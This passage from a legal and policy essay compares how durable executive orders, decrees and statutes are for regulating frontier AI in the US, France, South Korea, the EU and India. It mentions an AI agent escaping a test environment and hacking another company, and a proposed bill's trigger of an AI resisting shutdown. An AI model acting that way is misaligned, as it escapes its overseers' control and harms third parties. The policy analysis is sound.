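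Courts can also overturn a repeal. Ronald Reagan's transport officials scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly choose belts and that drivers would detach them. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

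The justices applied the same kind of review to an informal programme in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). A memorandum the department issued in 2012, under Obama, let people who came to the United States illegally as children apply for temporary protection from deportation and for work permits. About 700,000 people had this status when the acting secretary, Elaine Duke, ended the programme in September 2017, after the Attorney General told her it was unlawful.

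The Court agreed that the department could end the programme, but it ruled by five votes to four that Duke had not done so properly. The Attorney General had objected to the benefits, such as work permits, and Duke had not considered ending those while keeping the protection from deportation. She had also ignored how much people had come to rely on the programme in their studies, jobs and families. Her successor gave fuller reasons nine months later, but the Court judged the decision mainly on the reasons Duke had given. The programme was still running when Trump's first term ended, seven months after the ruling.

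The government created that programme without consulting the public, so a measure can get this protection without being a formal regulation. But it must be an agency's measure, so nobody can use the APA to challenge a president's reasons for revoking an executive order.

This protection would probably be weaker for AI safety rules than for immigration. Few people would have standing to challenge the repeal, and a developer that no longer has to file reports has no reason to sue. In *State Farm* the plaintiffs were insurers, who pay more when cars are less safe. The nearest equivalent for frontier AI might be an insurer that covers hospitals or banks against cyberattacks and had used the developers' reports to set its premiums.

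### How long executive orders last

*To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) uses survival analysis to study presidents' revocations of executive orders from 1937 to 2013. Medical researchers use the same method to study how long patients live after treatment. Here it estimates the risk that a president will revoke an order in each year it remains in force, and how much that risk depends on factors such as which party holds the White House.

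Presidents revoked a quarter of the orders, according to *Thrower 2017 AJPS*, a set of study notes on Knowt. An order that rested on a recent statute had about a 30% lower risk of revocation than one that did not, and an order signed while the other party controlled part of Congress had about a 20% lower risk. The usual explanation for the 20% figure is that presidents write more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress. Orders were more likely to be revoked under a president from the opposing party.

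A statute that merely permits an order leaves the next president free to revoke it, so a 30% reduction in the risk of revocation seems plausible. But these estimates are rough. Lowande and Poznansky corrected and reran Thrower's data, and found that 65 orders had the wrong revoking president and that many results shrank or changed direction depending on which other factors they included. The finding on disagreement between the two presidents held up best. Another problem is that a single 1986 order, in which Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, accounted for about 23% of the revocations in the original data.

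*Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky 2024) covers nearly 6,500 US executive orders from 1937 to January 2021. Presidents had never revoked 74% of them. The chance that an order would be revoked in the next presidential term was 11% on average, and about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party. Presidents from the signer's own party made more than half of the revocations, and the signers themselves made 29%. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, presidents revoked 31% of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013 and amended 21%.

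These averages are a poor guide to the fate of an order on frontier AI. Many surviving orders cover routine subjects or have outlived their purpose, and nobody has bothered to revoke them. On divisive subjects, presidents reverse each other almost automatically. Reagan barred foreign organisations that provide abortions from US aid, and every change of party in the White House since has brought a reversal. The Republican platform of 2024 promised to repeal Order 14110, so the order had almost no chance of surviving Trump's return.

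New presidents may also be revoking more of their predecessors' orders. In their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's. Trump revoked 67 of Biden's on his first day back in office in 2025.

Lowande and Poznansky mainly argue that some orders last because their results are hard to reverse. If a president sells land or declassifies a document, a successor cannot easily get the land back or make the information secret again. Presidents revoked 21% of the orders with such results and 30% of the others. Most orders had such results until the early 1950s, but only about one in five has had them since the Reagan years. Orders that only create a task force or tell agencies to draft a plan are easy to revoke.

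Most of Order 14409 would be easy to undo, since Trump told agencies to prioritise, coordinate and design a framework. Some of its effects would still outlast a revocation. If the clearinghouse helps a bank fix a software flaw, the flaw stays fixed, and officials who have learned to test a model for hacking skills will still know how.

An order that has lasted for decades can still be revoked. Lowande and Poznansky cite Clinton's order on environmental justice as having survived two hostile presidents. Trump revoked it in January 2025, a year after their article came out and almost 31 years after Clinton signed it.

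### Repealing a decree in France

In French law, nobody has a right to have a regulation kept in force. The code on relations between the public and the administration lets an authority amend or repeal a regulation for any reason and at any time. In *Vannier* (1961), the Council of State dismissed a complaint from the owner of an old television after the state stopped broadcasting in the only format the set could receive.

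A French government does not generally have to give reasons for repealing a decree or consult the public, so *Regents* has no real French equivalent. The Council of State checks that the repeal is legal and does not rest on an obvious error. In *KPMG* (2006), it also held that the government must give people time to adapt when a sudden change would seriously disturb their contracts or businesses. It annulled the government's new code of ethics for auditors to the extent that the code applied to existing contracts without a transition period. A decree lifting burdens from AI developers would rarely need such a period, but one closing a state testing service that companies depended on might.

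Some formalities can keep a new government from repealing a decree on its first day. If the Council of State had to examine a decree, it must also examine the repeal, which normally takes weeks. If the president signed a decree after debate in the Council of Ministers, a prime minister cannot repeal it alone. So when the president's opponents win the National Assembly, the new prime minister can repeal the decrees of earlier prime ministers but needs the president's signature to repeal those debated in the Council of Ministers.

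In France, a decree that rests on a statute is almost as easy to repeal as an autonomous decree, whereas in the United States an agency rule is much harder to undo than an executive order. The French exception is a decree that the statute needs in order to be applied. In *Association France Nature Environnement* (2000), an environmental federation had asked the prime minister for two decrees under a 1986 statute that restricts building near the coast. One would list the estuary towns that counted as coastal, and the other the largest estuaries, whose banks would get the same protection as the seashore. The prime minister did not reply, which French law treats as a refusal.

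The Conseil d'Etat annulled the refusal on 28 July 2000. It held that the power to make regulations includes a duty to adopt, within a reasonable time, the measures that a statute necessarily requires, unless France's international commitments prevent it. The government had found the lists difficult to draw up but had taken far longer than was reasonable. The court gave the prime minister six months to issue the decrees, with a penalty of 1,000 francs (about €150) for each day of delay after that. The federation had asked for four months and 10,000 francs a day.

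Deffigier (2003), in *L'obligation pour le gouvernement de prendre les règlements d'application de la loi*, explains that the government's duty to issue implementing decrees can arise in two ways. A statute may be impossible to apply without the decree, as with the list of the largest estuaries, which required the government to choose among them. Or Parliament may have told the government to issue a decree, even if courts could apply the statute without one. In 1996, judges applied the coastal statute to a town on the Rance estuary before any list of coastal towns existed, but the prime minister still had to issue the list. The duty ends if Parliament repeals or amends the statute.

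Suppose Parliament passes a statute requiring developers to report serious AI incidents and leaves the form and deadlines to a decree. A new prime minister who dislikes the statute could simplify the form and lengthen the deadlines as far as the statute allows. Repealing the decree without replacing it would be unlawful if the reporting requirement could not take effect without it. The 2022 statute on police drones gives a new government more freedom because it permits the police to film but doesn't require them to. An interior minister could tell prefects to stop authorising flights without changing the statute or its decree.

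The government has a duty to issue decrees, but it can take a long time to do so. Deffigier notes that the courts usually consider one to two years reasonable, have once accepted 22 months because of special circumstances, and treat deadlines in a statute as non-binding. Many French prime ministers stay in office for less time than that. Even after the court order of 2000, the government took until March 2004 to publish the list of coastal towns on estuaries. A government that opposes a statute on AI could delay it for much of a presidential term with few consequences.

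American courts have a similar power. Under the APA, they can compel an agency to take a step it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited this to specific steps that the law requires. A court could therefore enforce a requirement that the secretary of commerce test each covered model within thirty days, but not a duty to "promote safe AI", which is too vague.

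A new government that wants to remove the duty itself needs the legislature to repeal it. In the United States, a repeal normally needs sixty votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and the president's party seldom has that many alone. In France, a government with a majority in the National Assembly can usually get a repeal within months. A statute on AI therefore gives less protection against a strong new majority in France than in the United States. If the National Assembly is divided, however, there may be no party with enough votes to repeal it.

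### Whether an act can last without a statute

One reply is that formal authority matters less than it seems, because contracts, company habits and agreement between the political parties can preserve a policy that no statute protects. Liu's best example is NIST's cybersecurity framework, a voluntary guide to managing the risk of cyberattacks. Obama ordered it in 2013 and NIST published it in 2014. In 2016, officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 Trump, from the other party, told agencies to adopt it and to report within ninety days how they were doing so. Agencies that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets. The framework then spread to contractors, and Ohio, Utah and several other states passed laws that give a company a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if its security follows such a framework.

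By contrast, Obama's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights never became law. He published it in 2012 as a set of voluntary principles and in 2015 drafted a bill to make them enforceable. Industry said the draft would slow innovation, privacy groups said it was full of loopholes, and no member of Congress would sponsor it. Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. The government could make its own agencies and contractors follow a security framework, but it was not Facebook's customer and had no similar power over how Facebook used personal data.

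By this measure, AI testing has a good chance of surviving a change of government, because the federal government buys a great deal of AI and developers want its business. CAISI's survival supports the argument. So does Order 14409, because some of its tasks resemble those in the order Trump revoked sixteen months earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service. Democrats and Republicans both want the government to know what new models can do.

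But statutes helped the cybersecurity framework spread. Congress confirmed NIST's role in 2014, an older statute had already made agencies audit their security, and state legislatures provide the protection from lawsuits. The framework is still voluntary for private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Agreement between the parties also preserves only what they agree on. The voluntary tests, which the large developers accepted, survived the change of president in 2025, but the compulsory reports did not.

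Contracts are not very secure either. The Defense Department's two-year agreement with Anthropic broke down after seven months, while the same president and defence secretary were still in office. A company's habit of cooperating may be no more secure once a competitor gains by dropping it. Developers release new models every few weeks, so a thirty-day wait can put a company behind its competitors.

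A voluntary scheme that lasts may also change in ways its drafters did not intend. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank sceptical of regulation, warns in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that a review based on classified benchmarks can "grow teeth later". Officials could use it to press developers over lawful content, for example. The limits in Order 14409 are as easy to revoke as the rest of it. A new president could ask for the 90 days of access in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May 2026, or delete the sentence ruling out compulsory licensing. However, neither the deletion nor years of cooperation would create a power to license models.

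## Enabling statutes for frontier AI in South Korea, the European Union and Congress

In South Korea and the European Union (EU), the legislature decided by statute what developers of the most capable AI models must do, and the executive can set or adjust technical details, such as how much computing power brings a model under the rules. Several bills in Congress would work similarly.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree

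South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The president's enforcement decree, the Korean equivalent of a French implementing decree, took effect the same day.

Under Article 32 of the Act, a developer must identify, assess and reduce the risks of a covered AI system throughout its life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The duty covers systems trained with more computing than a threshold that the Act leaves to a presidential decree. The decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same as in Biden's Order 14110, and adds two conditions. The system must use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the rules took effect, the ministry said that no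 existing model met all three conditions.

The penalties are light. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a breach, and a company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. The ministry also promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

Article 75 of the Korean Constitution lets the president issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates "with the scope specifically defined", and on what is necessary to enforce statutes. If the decree also required developers to get the ministry's approval before releasing a model, it would go beyond the Act, which has no such requirement. A developer punished under that provision could argue in an ordinary court that it was unlawful. If the Supreme Court, which has the last word on that question, agreed, the courts would refuse to apply the provision in that case. It would remain in the decree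 until the government changed it, much as with the French plea of illegality. If the provision directly infringed the developer's basic rights, the developer could also ask the Constitutional Court to strike it down.

The Constitutional Court can also strike down the statute if it delegates too much. The test is whether people could roughly predict the decree's contents from the statute. Article 32 is somewhat vulnerable because it sets no upper or lower limit on the figure. But it does specify what to measure and what developers must then do, and a decree can reasonably set a figure that engineers expect to change.

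The decree's two extra conditions raise the opposite problem. Article 32 based the duty only on the amount of computing, so the government has arguably narrowed what the legislature wrote. The developers who escape the duty have no reason to challenge the change in court.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU legislature put its threshold in the statute. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the Korean figure. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can try to show that its model is an exception.

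The European Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a regulation that amends or supplements a statute with the legislature's permission. This permission lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. Either can revoke it earlier, or block a delegated act by objecting within three months. The AI Act also provides for implementing acts, which set out how to apply the rules, such as how the Commission picks independent experts to evaluate a model. A committee of national officials votes on drafts of these acts.

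Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits delegated acts to "non-essential elements" of a statute and requires the statute to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the delegation. The Court of Justice explained what counts as essential in *Parliament v Council* (2012). The Council had adopted rules for patrols at the EU's sea borders as a mere supplement to the EU's code on border controls. The rules covered when guards could stop a ship and where they should take the people on board. The Court held that these were political choices and that the powers interfered with people's fundamental rights, so only the legislature could make such rules. It annulled the Council's decision but kept it in effect until the legislature replaced it. The French Council of State reasoned similarly when it advised that police drones needed a statute.

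A company can also win this kind of case. In 2013 the Commission adopted a regulation on energy labels for vacuum cleaners, based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless machines, objected that cleaners with bags lose suction as they fill. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that the parent directive's requirement to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use" was an essential element, which the Commission could not ignore. The General Court, the lower EU court, annulled the regulation in November 2018, five years after Dyson sued.

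The Commission could lower the threshold for AI models to 10<sup>24</sup> operations by delegated act, because Article 51 lets it amend the figure. It could not use a delegated act to make providers obtain approval before releasing a model, since that would be a new and essential duty. A member state, the European Parliament or the Council could challenge a delegated act within two months. A company could do so if the act affected it directly and needed no further measures to apply. After the deadline, a company fined by the Commission could still challenge the act as a defence.

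Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power US officials lacked in June 2026. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider can challenge the decision in the General Court.

### India's advisory of March 2024

India's government tried to control AI releases without a statute written for the purpose. On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory that they needed the government's "explicit permission" before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to users in India. They also had to label the output as possibly unreliable and report back within fifteen days. The ministry had recently criticised Google over an answer its Gemini chatbot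 gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

The ministry cited the Information Technology Act of 2000 and rules made under it in 2021 as its legal basis. These require intermediaries (companies that host or carry other people's content) to exercise due diligence, and an intermediary that fails to do so can lose its legal protection for unlawful content that users post. Neither text mentions permission to release software. The Act does let the government add guidelines that intermediaries must follow, but it has to prescribe them in formal rules that go before Parliament, and an advisory is not a formal rule. It is also doubtful whether a company whose own model generates the answers is an intermediary.

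Start-ups protested, and a junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, wrote on social media that the permission requirement applied only to large platforms, although the text did not say so. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the permission and reporting requirements. The original had lasted two weeks, too short for any court to rule on it. The government would probably have lost in court. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a formal rule under the same Act, partly because the rule went beyond what the Act allowed. That rule had let a government unit mark online content about the government as false.

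Large companies might well have obeyed the first advisory anyway, to protect their relations with the ministry. As far as anyone can tell, public criticism made the ministry back down, and a quieter industry might have accepted the requirement for years.

### How much a legislature may hand over

A statute that said only "The government may restrict AI models that endanger the public" would be enough to authorize restrictions in some countries but not in others.

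In the United States, a standard such as "endanger the public" would probably be precise enough. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, Congress had let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, which Franklin Roosevelt did by executive order. The Court found that Congress had said nothing about when the president should use the power. A few months later it rejected codes of fair competition that industries wrote and the president approved. But in 1943 the justices accepted an instruction to regulate radio in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which is hardly more precise. In 2025 they upheld, by six votes to three, a fund for telephone and internet services whose size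 Congress had left to an agency and a private body.

The one-sentence statute could still fail under the major questions doctrine. A court might accept that Congress had given enough guidance but find that a vague phrase did not clearly authorise a power as broad as licensing every frontier model. American drafters therefore have more reason to worry about stating the power explicitly than about limiting it.

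In France, the Constitutional Council would very probably strike the sentence down. Parliament must itself make the main choices on subjects that Article 34 of the Constitution reserves to it, and French lawyers call a failure to do so *incompétence négative*. In July 2015 the Council struck down a provision of an intelligence statute that allowed surveillance of communications sent or received abroad. Parliament had left details to decrees and had not said how the services could use the data, how long they could keep it or when they had to destroy it. The Council held that Parliament had to set these rules itself because they concerned the guarantees that protect civil liberties. Parliament passed a fuller version of the provision that November.

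The Korean Constitutional Court would ask whether a developer could predict the decree's content from the enabling sentence, and a developer could not. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the legislature to define the scope and duration of a delegation, and the sentence defines neither.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Order 14409. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would write CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, into law. The commerce secretary "shall" establish the centre within 60 days, and its director "shall" evaluate AI systems. This would fix the weakness that let Lutnick rename the centre without asking Congress. But the centre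 would evaluate models with public information or information that companies gave voluntarily, and the draft's table of contents lists no power to suspend a model.

The draft would require developers to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models and to submit to outside auditors licensed by CAISI, with a civil penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Industry critics called the auditing aggressive. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), which the industry wanted. Unless Congress barred it, a developer could challenge CAISI's final decisions under the APA.

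In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's part on frontier models as a separate bill, according to Obernolte's office in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish a report on a new model by the time of its release and must report serious incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A new under secretary of commerce must issue the main regulations within 180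 days, after public comment, and may raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, Congress would have to lower the computing threshold, whereas the Korean government and the European Commission would not need their legislatures to act.

The commerce secretary "may" suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without human oversight. The secretary can issue a provisional order of up to 45 days before making the full written finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger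 is too imminent. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. The secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed. Violating an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violator can go to prison for ten years.

Court review is fuller than under the export statute but comes late. The developer can ask the department for a hearing within ten days, at which the secretary must justify the order. Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer argues that the section itself or the secretary's authority under the Act is unconstitutional. Once the order is final, the federal district court in Washington decides whether it is arbitrary or unlawful, and the developer can appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

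The controls on Anthropic's models lasted eighteen days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would have covered that whole period, and no judge would have reviewed its merits. A company that believed the secretary was punishing it for its opinions would apparently also have to wait for review, because it would be challenging the order, not the section of the Act. A court might read the restriction on review narrowly to avoid that result.

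The bill's most unusual clause would make the section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not enforce any other restriction on that ground, and the developer could sue at once. Under Jackson's framework in the steel seizure case, the power of a president who imposed such a restriction by executive order would be at its lowest ebb. But the clause depends on the reason for the restriction. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick referred to military intelligence abroad, and a future secretary could cite the same export rule and argue that the clause did not apply. Anthropic would answer that the real ground was the danger from a jailbroken model, and the bill does cover restrictions that rest on that ground "in substantial part". Anthropic would then have trouble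 showing that the danger was catastrophic, because flaws that other public models could also find would hardly threaten a billion dollars in damage.

The Act would let state attorneys general who opt in sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaching the reporting and auditing duties. If a president told the US Attorney General to ignore the Act, as Trump did with the TikTok ban, California could still enforce it.

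Sponsors introduced HB9925 on 23 July, and it went to the House energy and commerce committee and the science committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the provision's targets. By early December Trahan had published a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

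#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would direct the secretary of homeland security to require, within 90 days, that certain companies keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The secretary "may" order a shutdown or a milder measure after an incident, such as a system resisting a shutdown instruction or causing ten deaths.

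A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but must obey it in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company can then go to the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order. This gets a company before a judge much sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the shutdown order has no end date, so a company that loses in court depends on the secretary to lift it. A company that disobeys faces penalties of up to $20 million a day.

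Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) links the bill to the export controls on Anthropic and to an incident that came to light a week before the bill, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and it would be hard to apply to the case. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time. It covers technology that a company makes available to others, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Homeland Security could argue that breaking into another company's systems is no longer part of a test, and a court might agree, but a drafter who had known about the incident would have settled the question in the text.

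The bill also does little about models that anyone can download, because a developer cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. Rep. Ted Lieu has acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect these models, according to his office. The bill is in committee as H.R. 9917, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*.

If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they would conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law authorises a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer that Homeland Security ordered to shut down a runaway system could argue that only Commerce had that power. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) criticises lawmakers for leaving unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

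#### Prospects

Other bills go further. In July Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one on testing frontier models before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe two new proposals, a draft called the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Schiff's bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize what the Trump administration already does.

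None of these bills is close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) blamed a lack of consensus and Trump's opposition to regulation. In mid-September, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance of acting before the November elections was essentially gone. Any bill not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

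### Acting by order first, or legislating first

Supporters of executive orders argue from that calendar that a government that sees a dangerous model in June cannot wait for a committee that may report the following spring. Advocates of a statute reply that only the first law is slow, and that once the FRONTIER Act was in force, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order within hours. That is a good argument for passing a statute before an emergency, but it does not help a government that has no statute when the emergency comes. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened enough, as it did after the attacks of September 2001, but statutes written in a few weeks tend to grant more power than anyone intended.

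Secret threats are another reason to act first. The National Security Agency may know that a model can break into military networks but be unable to tell Congress in public why it wants a rule. A statute has to state the rule, but the evidence can stay secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could black out sensitive parts of a published order and send Congress a classified annex within three days. American judges also read classified evidence in private, for example in sanctions cases. If the government cannot tell a legislature even what kind of power it wants, the legislature cannot set limits on that power.

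Supporters of Order 14409 can also argue that it replaced improvised telephone calls with a process. The Congressional Research Service says early access may help officials find weaknesses sooner, but warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part or the criteria are too narrow. It adds that the order depends on money Congress has already appropriated, and that the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

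The argument would be stronger if the process had stayed the same. The framework was still secret in October, and in the first week of December, Hashim and colleagues report, the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Six companies had accepted audits in the September accord, so the deadline may only hold them to that promise. No federal statute requires other developers to meet it. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire auditors and would let the government check the auditors' independence before licensing them.

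A better reason to start with an executive order is that officials learn from it what a statute should say. The Kill Switch Act has difficulty with the Hugging Face attack because its drafters were guessing at an incident they had not yet seen. South Korea's threshold covered no existing model on the day it took effect. A year of voluntary tests would show legislators which measurements predict danger. They can also allow for what they don't know by writing the duties and limits themselves and leaving the numbers to a regulation, as the EU did. But a voluntary scheme cannot show them how developers behave under compulsion.

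Those who want a statute first care most about limits and review. The Center for American Progress wants access to the courts and suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. That would be difficult, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote and must instead pass a bill, which the president can veto. Congress would have more control if restrictions ended after 90 days unless a new statute extended them. The FRONTIER Act sets a 90-day limit but lets the secretary extend it.

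A statute can make an untrustworthy executive more dangerous, but one with a narrow trigger and a court that can act within days would leave a hostile official less room than the export rules do. Under the MONITOR Act, officials could simply withhold approval. A president who wanted to punish an AI company today would have to stretch an export rule or a purchasing law, and Anthropic has beaten part of one such attempt in court. Anyone who fears abuse under a statute might reasonably prefer the current rules, since each abuse now needs a doubtful legal theory. But such theories were enough to take Fable off the market for eighteen days, and Claude is still shut out of the Pentagon's systems. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a fairly narrow trigger, but its bar on early review would have to be removed.

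The remaining argument for a statute is that it lasts. This argument is strongest for the duties on developers, which a new president cannot cancel. The House bills both use "may" for their emergency powers, so a president who opposed those powers could leave them unused for four years. A legislature could instead require an official to act, but the official might then have to shut down a hospital's AI system because it met a definition in the statute.
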